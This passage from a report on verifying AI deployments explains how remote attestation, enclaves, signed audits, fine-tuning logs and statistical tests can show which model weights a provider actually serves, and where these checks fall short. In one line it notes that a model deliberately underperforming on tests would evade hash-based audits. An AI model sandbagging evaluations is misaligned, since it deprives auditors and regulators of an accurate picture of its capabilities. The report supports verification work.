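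The owner and the host each control part of the update process. The owner prepares a new image, and even a changed driver alters the measurements, so production keys stay locked until the new measurements are approved, as NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains. The host can decline to launch the new image. But the owner can retire the old key, so a host that keeps refusing updates may eventually be unable to start the model.

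Both the host and the owner can stop the service. The host can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the image. The owner can disable the key, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test that the model then fails to decrypt at startup. The test concerns startup, so a machine that already has the weights in memory might keep answering until its next restart, and cutting the power is the surer way to stop it immediately.

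The design has no separate role for a regulator or other outside verifier. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the owner runs the service that checks the evidence and releases the key, or hires someone to do so. The owner also approves the software and weights. This suits an owner who fears that a customer will steal the model, but a regulator who suspects the owner of substituting another model would learn only that the machine is running something the owner approved. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires a new registration whenever the model file changes, including its digest (hash). An auditor who could see that record could compare the digest with that of the weights the auditor tested, as long as both digests were computed from the same form of the file.

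## How attestation shows what a machine is running

NVIDIA's design for customers' own machines releases the key to the weights only after the hardware has reported what software it loaded. Several companies now run AI services on the same principle, called remote attestation, and let the person sending a request check the report. Their documents explain how a remote party can tell what a machine has loaded. The evidence they describe is mostly about software, with surprisingly little about the weights.

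### One attested request

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs Cohere's models on a cloud company's machines. Neither company is supposed to be able to read customers' prompts, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a customer can check this. Suppose a hospital uses the service to summarise a patient's notes, and the service runs on a machine with an AMD processor.

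The process begins when the machine starts, before the hospital sends anything. Under secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it, so unsigned software cannot load. The graphics chip (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, has a similar safeguard. According to the software company Red Hat, an NVIDIA GPU verifies its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) before the operating system can communicate with the GPU.

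Secure boot accepts any version that carries the right signature, and it leaves nothing for a distant party to examine. The machine therefore also measures its software. Before each layer runs, the layer beneath it computes a hash of the new software and adds it to a protected register by this rule:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next piece of software)

A machine might load firmware, then the core of the operating system (the kernel), then the program that runs the model. Altering the kernel would change the register's value from the second step on. Software that loads later can add entries but cannot restore the expected value, because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash.

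On AMD machines, Cohere spreads the record over several registers, which Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| PCR4 | The boot chain and the kernel |
| PCR5 | The layout of the disk |
| PCR8 | The deployment's settings, including the policy on which packaged programs may run |
| PCR9 | The kernel's startup options, which include a hash of the read-only file system |
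| PCR11 | Every section of the operating system image |

The hospital runs a small program from Cohere, called a proxy, on its own computers. The proxy sends the machine a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the machine has to include that number in its report. Otherwise a dishonest host could replay a report it recorded while the machine was running approved software.

The AMD chip measures firmware from Microsoft's Azure cloud and signs its part of the report with a key built into the hardware. The firmware runs a virtual security module, and this module, rather than the chip, keeps and signs the registers. The evidence also includes a public encryption key, whose private half never leaves the machine's protected memory. If the evidence didn't include the public key, the host could pass on a genuine report from an approved machine, give the hospital a key that the host controlled,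 and read everything the hospital sent.

The proxy checks the signatures against AMD's certificates, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with approved values that Cohere has published. It sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. If any check fails, the proxy does not connect and the notes never leave the hospital.

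A key manager can require the same kind of evidence before it releases the key that decrypts the weights, as in NVIDIA's design. In the version Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected program sends the key manager a signed report containing a temporary public key. If the report passes the check, the key manager uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so only the program that produced the report can decrypt that key. Red Hat's tools follow the same order of challenge, evidence, verdict and key release. All this happens before the hospital's request arrives, because the weights must be in memory before the model can answer.

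The proxy now encrypts the patient's notes with the public key it has checked. The equipment that distributes requests among Cohere's machines can forward the message but not read it. The protected machine decrypts the notes, runs the model, encrypts the summary and sends it back with a certificate that the hospital's software can check. Cohere's web app displays a green shield beside each protected model, but Cohere warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing links it to the machine that served a particular request.

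On machines with Intel processors, Intel's verification service examines the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The proxy checks that token, so the customer relies on Intel's judgement as well as its chip.

The proxy repeats the check for every session, so a customer whose software checks every connection knows what the machine handling its request has loaded. Only customers who run the check get this assurance.

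### Why both chips have to attest

The processor's protection does not automatically extend to the GPU. As Red Hat explains, the GPU is outside the processor's trusted environment and cannot read the protected memory there. The processor has to send the prompt to the GPU, and whoever controls the machine could try to intercept it on the way or read it from the GPU.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a trusted environment of their own. The GPU and the processor agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. But Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted environment, because the processor manages the flow of data and supplies the measurements needed to trust the GPU. A customer needs the processor's attestation to know what program is sending the GPU work. The GPU's own attestation shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip running approved firmware,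 and whether it is in its protected mode or open to debugging.

In composite attestation, Intel's service checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's result in its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel can use a local checker instead of NVIDIA's service, but this still requires NVIDIA's reference values and the current status of NVIDIA's certificates.

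Large models make this harder. The imagined 140 GB model would not fit on either of the GPUs that Red Hat had tested for this purpose by May 2026. Red Hat's tools could attach only one protected GPU to each workload, so they could have run the 35 GB compressed copy but not the original. The largest models also pass data between many GPUs over fast connections, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the security of those connections in their paper.

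### Software, settings and weights

A passing report shows that a genuine chip started with the listed software and settings. Cohere lists the firmware, the kernel, the program that runs the model, the policy on what else may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the model separate from the protected program, which would be a generic loader that fetches and decrypts whatever model it receives. Anyone can normally read the loader's files, so the owner cannot store secret weights there unencrypted. A good loader could also serve many models and rarely need changing. But two machines with the same loader and settings will produce the same measurements, even if one runs a model that an auditor has examined and the other runs a model nobody has examined. The customer's check will pass on both.

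The report covers the weights only if the measurement includes them or their hash. If the weights are in a read-only file system, the hash of that file system covers them. The operator can instead put the expected hash in the measured settings, as long as the loader refuses any file that doesn't match. The loader can also hash the weights as it reads them and add the result to a register. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* notes that Intel's technology has a register that users can extend with their own measurements. With any of these methods, the verifier also needs to know that the loader works correctly, so someone has to read its code.

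The attestation report covers system prompts and filters if they are part of the measured settings, but not if the operator adds the prompt to each request later or runs the filter on another machine.

Encryption gives weaker evidence of which weights a machine is running. If the key manager gives the machine the key to only one model's file, the machine can decrypt only that file. But in the published designs, the owner normally decides which file each key opens, so this gives little assurance to a regulator who suspects the owner.

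A fresh nonce shows that the report is recent, but most of the measurements in it date from when the machine started. If an attacker later used a bug to take over the program, the registers could stay the same. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's servers reduce this risk by loading a signed list of permitted programs and then blocking any additions to it while they are running.

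A passing report also does not show that the software is any good. Cohere accepts that its code has to be trustworthy because it handles customers' prompts unencrypted. It says the code is open source and outsiders can rebuild it and get the same measurements. If so, a customer can connect source code to a running machine, which British inspectors spent years trying to do with Huawei's equipment, but someone still has to read the source to judge whether it is trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that forces a cloud company to install a compromised version, where customers would learn nothing useful from an unexplained hash. Researchers have also run safety tests inside trusted environments, so that the signed report ties the results to a particular model.

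### Control of the key

Whoever writes the policy for releasing the key decides which software can open the weights, so the key manager's location affects who has that control as well as whether the key stays secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations. The host's own key service is the most convenient, but the host could technically bypass the policy, and a thief who took over the owner's cloud account could rewrite it. Running the key manager on the owner's machines avoids both problems, but the owner then has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. The key manager can also run inside the trusted environment, where the key never leaves protected memory.

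For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key manager offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. It also mentions keeping the weights secret from the owner, who could train the model inside a trusted environment, or train it on well-guarded machines and then destroy the unencrypted copy. Either method would help with the spare copies that weaken shared custody, but the paper treats both as outside its scope.

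An outsider who had to approve each release policy could veto an update by withholding approval. None of the services described below gives a regulator that role.

### Apple's public log

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed the servers, wrote their software and at first ran them only in its own data centres, so it was the owner, operator and host. It promises that nobody except the user, not even its own staff, can see the user's data.

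Apple supports that promise with a transparency log, a public list of the measurements of all the code on its servers. Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without detection. Such logs usually have a fingerprint computed from every entry, so anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint can tell if the operator has rewritten the history. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in the log. To send one person's data to an altered server, Apple would have to list the altered software in the public log.

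Outside researchers can examine the software, but sometimes only after a delay. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. A phone may therefore trust software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect. TikTok's draft agreement allowed a similar delay of up to 30 days for code on its servers. Apple publishes the compiled programs and some of the security-critical source code, along with a simulated server for researchers to test. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a log cannot guarantee that anyone has read the software, although it does stop an operator from hiding a malicious version after installing it.

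Every Apple device runs the check automatically, but Apple also writes the software that performs it. A regulator that distrusted Apple would need to inspect that software too, or use its own checking program.

Apple's design is better evidence of privacy than of which model is running. Apple protects "all code and model assets" against tampering, which should make it hard for an intruder to replace the weights. But its commitments to researchers cover code and data handling, and don't include a way for an auditor to confirm that the model answering users is one the auditor has tested.

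In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using models that Apple had built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple also continued to use its own data centres, according to InfoQ (2026). The machines in Google's cloud use Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google should not be able to substitute another program without failing the check.

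Apple also wants outsiders to be able to inspect the host's operating system, which an ordinary trusted environment doesn't provide for because the protected program is supposed to be safe from the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview that summer, so not every machine yet matched the design described in the June announcement.

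### Cohere's, Google's and Meta's services

Cohere's service is the easiest of these for a customer to check independently. The customer runs the proxy and can compare the measurements with policies that Cohere publishes in signed releases, which a separate public log records. A security team can also confirm that the hash of the policy the proxy used matches the published file. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported at the service's launch that Cohere planned to make the full serving software open source, and Cohere's documentation now describes the code as open. The service protects customers' data and identifies the serving software, but it doesn't clearly prove which model answered, because the published list of measured items doesn't mention the weights.

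Google takes a more centralised approach in Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones and other devices. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the user's device checks the first server it contacts. That server and the ones behind it then check each other, and Google's systems compare the servers' evidence with "internal reference values". The user therefore relies on Google to check most of the chain, including the machines that run the model.

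Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs before the programs handle any traffic, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, reviewed the system. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google's description focuses on keeping data private and includes no way for users to match the weights to an audited model.

The service has also changed since then. In 2025, Google called it "ephemeral by design" because it discarded a user's data at the end of the session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) described this memory as planned. A service can keep passing attestation after such a change, because the operator approves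 the new software and publishes new hashes. To know whether the old promise still holds, an outsider has to find out what changed.

Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The app checks the server's attested software against a record kept by an outside company before sending any messages. Meta designed the system to prevent itself and WhatsApp from reading those messages, not to prove to an auditor which model wrote a summary.

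### Trust in the chip maker

All these checks ultimately depend on a key that a manufacturer put in a chip or uses to sign its verdicts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who stole a signing key could forge reports. A manufacturer could also make a mistake, or a government could pressure it. Customers can't look inside a chip to rule this out.

One response is to require evidence from more than one company. Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component on Google's cloud that could leak users' data if compromised, so a single stolen key should not be enough to fake that evidence. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, which makes it harder to add an unapproved one. For Google's own cloud customers, InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert is providing attestation separately from Google.

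Intel offers to prove that its verification service is running unmodified code, but the proof relies on another kind of Intel trusted environment. This would help a customer who worried that a rogue employee had tampered with the service, but not one who distrusted Intel's hardware.

Independence is harder to find when a cloud company designs its own chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that separate vendors and operators are less likely to collude. In Private AI Compute, Google owns the model, runs and hosts the service, designs the AI chips and keeps the internal keys. AMD provides some separation because its processors protect part of the system. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had also paired its first "confidential" AI chip with AMD processors instead of its own processors.

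Even when an independent chip signs a report, part of the evidence may still come from the host. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a virtual security module managed by Google reports on the boot process and kernel, while AMD's chip signs a separate report on the hardware and firmware. With Intel's technology, hardware registers cover the whole boot chain. A customer who is worried about Google should therefore check who signed each part of the evidence before relying on it.

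### Flaws and false alarms

A serious firmware bug could make a device misreport its state, so reports include version numbers that let a verifier reject firmware with known flaws. On AMD machines, Cohere expects the firmware to meet a minimum version. On Intel machines, it treats outdated firmware as a warning and leaves customers to judge whether the known problems matter to them.

This works only for flaws that somebody has found and reported, and only if the verifier keeps its policy up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that an owner who retires a flawed version must also withdraw its access to the key. Otherwise, the old version will still qualify.

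Attestation can also fail when nothing is wrong. Google Cloud's documentation warns that GPU attestation may report a mismatch in one measurement, and that the user has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again because an ordinary reboot doesn't help. The Trusted Computing Group worries that in large AI systems, a false result could cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. A regulator couldn't treat every failure as evidence of a swapped model without making false accusations, but it would get little value from the checks if it ignored failures because they were common.

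### The cost in speed

Encrypting the data that passes between the processor and the GPU takes time. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024), a benchmark study, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the chips, and the GPU's own calculations ran at nearly full speed. These figures are for an older generation of GPU and may not apply to a model spread across many machines.

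The objection is much weaker now that large companies run such services commercially. Google says its infrastructure can serve advanced models at millions of queries per second. The remaining difficulties are mostly in engineering, such as rebuilding the serving software so that staff cannot log in to fix it, and publishing new measurements with every update.

### The host's physical access

The host has physical access to the machine, but most of these protections are designed to stop someone who controls the software around the trusted environment. They offer much less protection against someone who can open the server. NVIDIA leaves physical attacks out of its design for customers' machines, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on a server's memory from the protection their trusted environments offer. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access to a server can undermine attestation.

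Apple plans for skilled attackers with physical access to its servers. It takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch, and checks it again at the data centre while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Ernst & Young also examined Apple's controls over preparing servers for the service, in a report covering May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple, *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls*, 2026).

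Apple assumes that an attacker might still compromise a few machines, so it limits what they would gain. An outside company's relay hides the user's internet address, and the system that assigns requests to servers does not receive the sender's identity. Each device encrypts its request so that only a small group of servers can read it. An attacker with one compromised server could read a small share of the traffic but could not pick out a particular person.

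These measures are much better suited to protecting users than to checking the company. They are designed for cases where the attacker controls a few machines and the company wants to keep the rest secure. A regulator who suspects a company of swapping its model must consider that the company may control every machine and have unlimited time with each. Google's guards and locked data centres keep strangers away from its servers, but they don't restrict Google in the same way.

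Attestation is therefore more convincing when the suspected party doesn't physically control the hardware. If Apple's software runs in Google's building, Apple would need Google's help to tamper with the servers physically, and Google would have to get past checks that Apple designed. When a company hosts its own model, an outside verifier also needs some check on who can reach the machines, such as seals, inspections or an observer on site.

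## Trials that tie an audit to the model later served

The attested AI services described above publish little about their weights, and their reports don't link those weights to anyone's test results. A few research groups have tried to give users evidence that a particular model passed a particular audit and that the same model wrote the answer they received.

### Three enclaves and a public log

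*Attestable Audits*, by Christoph Schnabl and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge, has the most complete design. It assumes the model's owner will not release the weights. The auditor shows its test code and questions only to the regulator, because an owner who saw them could train the model to pass. Everything runs in trusted environments, or enclaves, on machines owned by a third party that none of the others trust.

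The Cambridge team assumes that attackers can intercept and alter network traffic, copy a machine's memory, return it to an earlier state and exploit side channels. It does not try to prevent attackers from blocking the service, and it trusts the maker of the hardware.

The process has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the owner sends the encrypted weights to another enclave, which makes a compressed copy. That enclave signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions.
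2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave receives the model from the owner and the test from the auditor, both encrypted. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the signing, and publishes a single overall score.
3. **Serve.** A third enclave downloads the earlier statements from a public log and includes them in its own attestation, which the user checks before sending a prompt. The owner loads the weights, and the enclave shuts down if their hash is wrong. Otherwise it answers the prompt and signs a final statement.

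| Step | What the signed statement links |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Hash of the full model and hash of the compressed copy |
| Audit | Hash of the tested model, hash of the test's code and questions, and the score |
| Serve | Hash of the serving model, the user's prompt, the answer and the score |

A user who finds the same model hash in the last two statements knows that the audited weights produced the answer, as long as the hardware is sound. The user can also keep the final statement and show it to a regulator if the answer is harmful.

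In the paper's pseudocode for the audit step, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score separately. The main text describes a signature that also covers the score. A real system would need that signature, because otherwise somebody could attach a different score to the signed hashes.

The score also depends on the instructions the auditor gave the model. In one test, the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant. The hash of the weights doesn't cover that prompt, so an operator could use a different one.

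User sessions could be slow to start with this method. Each session gets a fresh enclave to prevent one user's prompts from leaking to another, and copying the model into an enclave took up to two minutes in the prototype. An operator could shorten the wait by keeping spare enclaves loaded with the model, but would have to pay for them. The published measurements cover the tests and don't include a service with real users.

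### The cost of the Cambridge prototype

The team tested a compressed, 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on ordinary processors without a GPU. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (real users' messages to a chatbot). For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit copy without an enclave and the full 16-bit model on a GPU. Speed and price are per token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes.

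| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost roughly twice as much because the team had to rent a larger machine. Most of the extra cost and delay came from working without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes.

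*Attestable Audits* reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this appears to be too low. That ratio matches the cost of an ordinary processor with no enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

The team expected a version with attested GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Even that estimate may be too high, since the benchmark of NVIDIA's attested GPUs described earlier found only a small slowdown. The prototype's cost is therefore weak evidence against the approach.

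The choice of hardware also affects whom the parties must trust. Amazon both made the enclave technology and hosted the machines, so the prototype would not reassure anyone who distrusted Amazon. The team suggests repeating the steps on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which attestation to accept. But the weights and test questions would then be inside every maker's enclave, so a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

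### Auditing a compressed copy

The prototype tested a compressed model because enclave memory was limited. The protocol lets an owner audit a compressed copy and then serve the full model, using the first signed statement to link the two. That statement proves that the copy was made from the full model by a known procedure, but not that the two behave alike.

The Cambridge results give only modest support for treating the compressed copy as a substitute for the full model. The full model did better on exam questions and summaries, but compression may not explain the whole gap, because the two models also ran on different software and with different limits on text length.

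The rates of toxic replies look closer, at 12 in 500 for the copy in the enclave and 13 in 500 for the full model. But with so few toxic replies, the test could easily have missed a 50% higher rate in one of the models. It also mostly measured responses to ordinary messages, because only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in 500, tried to talk the model out of its safety training. Even with identical totals, the two models could have failed on different prompts.

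In a separate comparison that left out the uncompressed model, the team counted 10 toxic replies from a 2-bit copy, 12 from a 4-bit copy and 11 from an 8-bit copy. Kaya's experiments, described earlier, did include the uncompressed models, and the effect of compression on refusals varied by model.

The same problem arises if an auditor tests the full model and the operator serves a compressed copy to save money. An operator can avoid it by serving the exact file the auditor tested, whether compressed or full. An attested GPU could have held the full Llama model, but the team expects models too large for one GPU will still need the preparation step.

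### Recording the work and checking it later

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTune, a system for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a secret model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The company might skip some of the training, start from a cheaper model or later answer requests with a different one. Fine-tuning also matters to auditors because it produces new weights that an audit of the original model does not cover.

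Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to run all of this inside enclaves. Their platform allowed an enclave only 16 GB of memory, and training needs memory for much more than the weights. Companies also spread large models across many machines, and not all of the chips support trusted environments. When the team trained a small image model entirely inside an enclave, it took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8, but part of that gap arose because the enclave ran on a CPU and the ordinary training used a GPU. Limited memory and mixed hardware are better reasons for checking only part of the work in an enclave.

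AFTune leaves the main work on ordinary GPUs. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each sending numbers to the next. AFTune groups a few layers and a few training steps into a block. The company saves the numbers that cross each block's boundaries, along with the weights at certain points, and sends the customer hashes of the saved data. The customer later picks some blocks to check. For each one, an enclave at the company loads the saved data, checks them against the hashes, and repeats the calculation.

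The company under suspicion computes the hashes itself, but they are still useful because each block's output is the next block's input, so the records must fit together. The chain starts from the customer's own data and the hash of the original model, which the company must publish before signing a contract. If the company cheats, at least one block will contain a result that doesn't follow from its inputs.

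The customer can check every block or a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the customer checks ten, each check has about a 90% chance of missing the false blocks. The chance that all ten miss is roughly 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the customer has about a 65% chance of catching the company. If only one block is false, the chance of catching it falls to 1%. The company must send its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick.

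Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting different kinds of cheating when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the company does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Corrupts 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
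| Corrupts 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that cuts corners to save money. They are much less reliable at detecting a small, deliberate change, which may worry a safety regulator more. A customer who wanted certainty would have to check every block.

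### AFTune's overhead and the problem of rounding

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, AFTune's recording made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower, depending on the model and block size, and used 131 to 304 GB of storage for 2,048 examples. Recording made inference 4% to 15% slower and used about 1 to 4 MB per request. Checking one block of a request in an enclave took 6 to 27 seconds.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small differences between its result and the recorded one. At the 16-bit precision often used for language models, this tolerance was large enough to hide some deliberate changes to an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision when a customer wants to check inference, which doubles the memory needed for the weights. They used 16-bit by default and don't list a different setting for the inference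 timings, so the reported slowdown probably doesn't include the effect of switching to 32-bit. The timed requests also took only about a third of a second before recording was added, and the slowdown may be different for long answers.

AFTune links an answer to weights whose hash the company has committed to, but it does not test whether the model is safe. An auditor who had tested weights with the same hash could tie that audit to the answer. Unlike the Cambridge design, which stops the wrong model before it answers, AFTune can expose it only afterwards.

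AFTune lets a customer check a large service by sampling. Suppose a company secretly sends one request in 100 to an entirely different model, and any block from such a request would fail the check. A customer who checked one block from each of 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of catching the substitution. At 27 seconds per check, one enclave would need a little over two hours. The result would cover only requests that the company had recorded and committed to in advance.

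The method also partly makes up for the lack of reproducible builds for weights, because a customer can check pieces of the training without repeating all of it. However, the published trials cover fine-tuning of fairly small models, and training a large model from scratch would produce far more data to store and check.

### Pilots with Anthropic, Google and government institutes

AI companies and outside evaluators have also tried enclaves together, mainly to protect both sides' secrets. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's normal service reveals them to the company, which might train on them by accident or on purpose. A company that hands over its weights risks losing valuable property.

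In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic and the institute each kept their material on their own servers and sent it to an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud. Both had to approve the code before it ran.

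In the pilot, GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but it did not protect either side's actual confidential assets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

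Google DeepMind took that step in a pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The company supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested the model with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

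The setup was meant to hide the weights from the evaluators and the prompts and replies from Google. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies to its prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the enclave ran on Google's cloud with a single H100 GPU, which has 80 GB of memory. The enclave loaded uncompressed weights, so the evaluators apparently did not have to test a smaller substitute. The report gives no model scores or timings, and its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from NVIDIA.

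The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. OpenMined's software lets a company hide parts of its code while proving that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Gemini's code relied on too many proprietary functions for this to work within the project, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce the operating system's builds, because these need private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

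Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators had no independent host to protect them. The result is good evidence that companies can use enclaves with valuable weights and unpublished tests, but weaker evidence that an evaluator could keep a test secret from a company determined to see it.

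The pilot, as Trask and colleagues describe it, also had no step for comparing the weights in the enclave with those used to answer the public's requests to Gemini. The Cambridge prototype includes this step but has been tried only with a small open model.

### Larger models and better audits

These trials make it plausible that a company could attach a signed audit result to a model and let users check it, at least when the model fits on one GPU. Frontier models often need many GPUs, and the 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal information about a model. Trask and colleagues list large clusters as the next step. They also consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. The agreements and the review would both take longer if a company updated its model every few weeks.

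A signed score is only as informative as the test behind it. The Cambridge prototype can prove that a model produced toxic replies to 2.4% of one set of prompts, but someone still has to decide whether those were the right prompts and whether 2.4% is acceptable. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verifying AI systems, outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how companies develop their models. Comparing hashes also wouldn't catch a model that deliberately does worse on tests than it can, because its hash would be the same during the audit and afterwards.

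Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to inflate the score, but also harder for the public to judge the test. In the Cambridge design, anyone can compare hashes to confirm that two models were given the same test, but only the auditor and the regulator can read the questions. Users who trust the hardware still have to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a good test.

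## Testing from outside whether the model has been swapped

Enclaves and signed statements work only if the provider agrees to use them. Customers whose provider offers neither can still send questions and study the answers. A single answer reveals little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies of the same model often answer the same question differently. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models were unreliable about their own size and compression, and that the operator's system prompt could change the name a model gave. Most researchers therefore compare many answers.

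### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as one running Meta's published Llama weights. The test then estimates how likely it is that two sets of answers from the same model would differ this much.

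This requires a way to measure the distance between the sets. Gao and colleagues' preferred method lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = (average match within the service's answers) + (average match within the reference answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer matches those in the other set about as often as it matches the rest of its own, so the distance between the sets is close to zero.

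Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer. In ten runs each, the reference copy returns "red" five times and "blue" five times, while the service returns "red" nine times and "blue" once. Two of the reference copy's ten answers match 44% of the time, two of the service's match 80% of the time, and one answer from each match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.44 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

To find out how often chance would produce such a result, the tester pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. About 14% of the random splits give a distance of at least 0.24, so the result is weak evidence of a swap. If the tester collected twice as many answers and saw the same proportions, chance would produce a distance that large only about 1.4% of the time.

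The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference at that rate. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median power was 77.4% against compressed copies of five models and copies with a hidden statistical watermark.

Swaps between unrelated models were easier to detect. The test caught all of them, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few customers would mind that change.

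*AgentProv* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It compares which tools two models choose in the same situations, rather than the text they write.

### Companies that host the same open model

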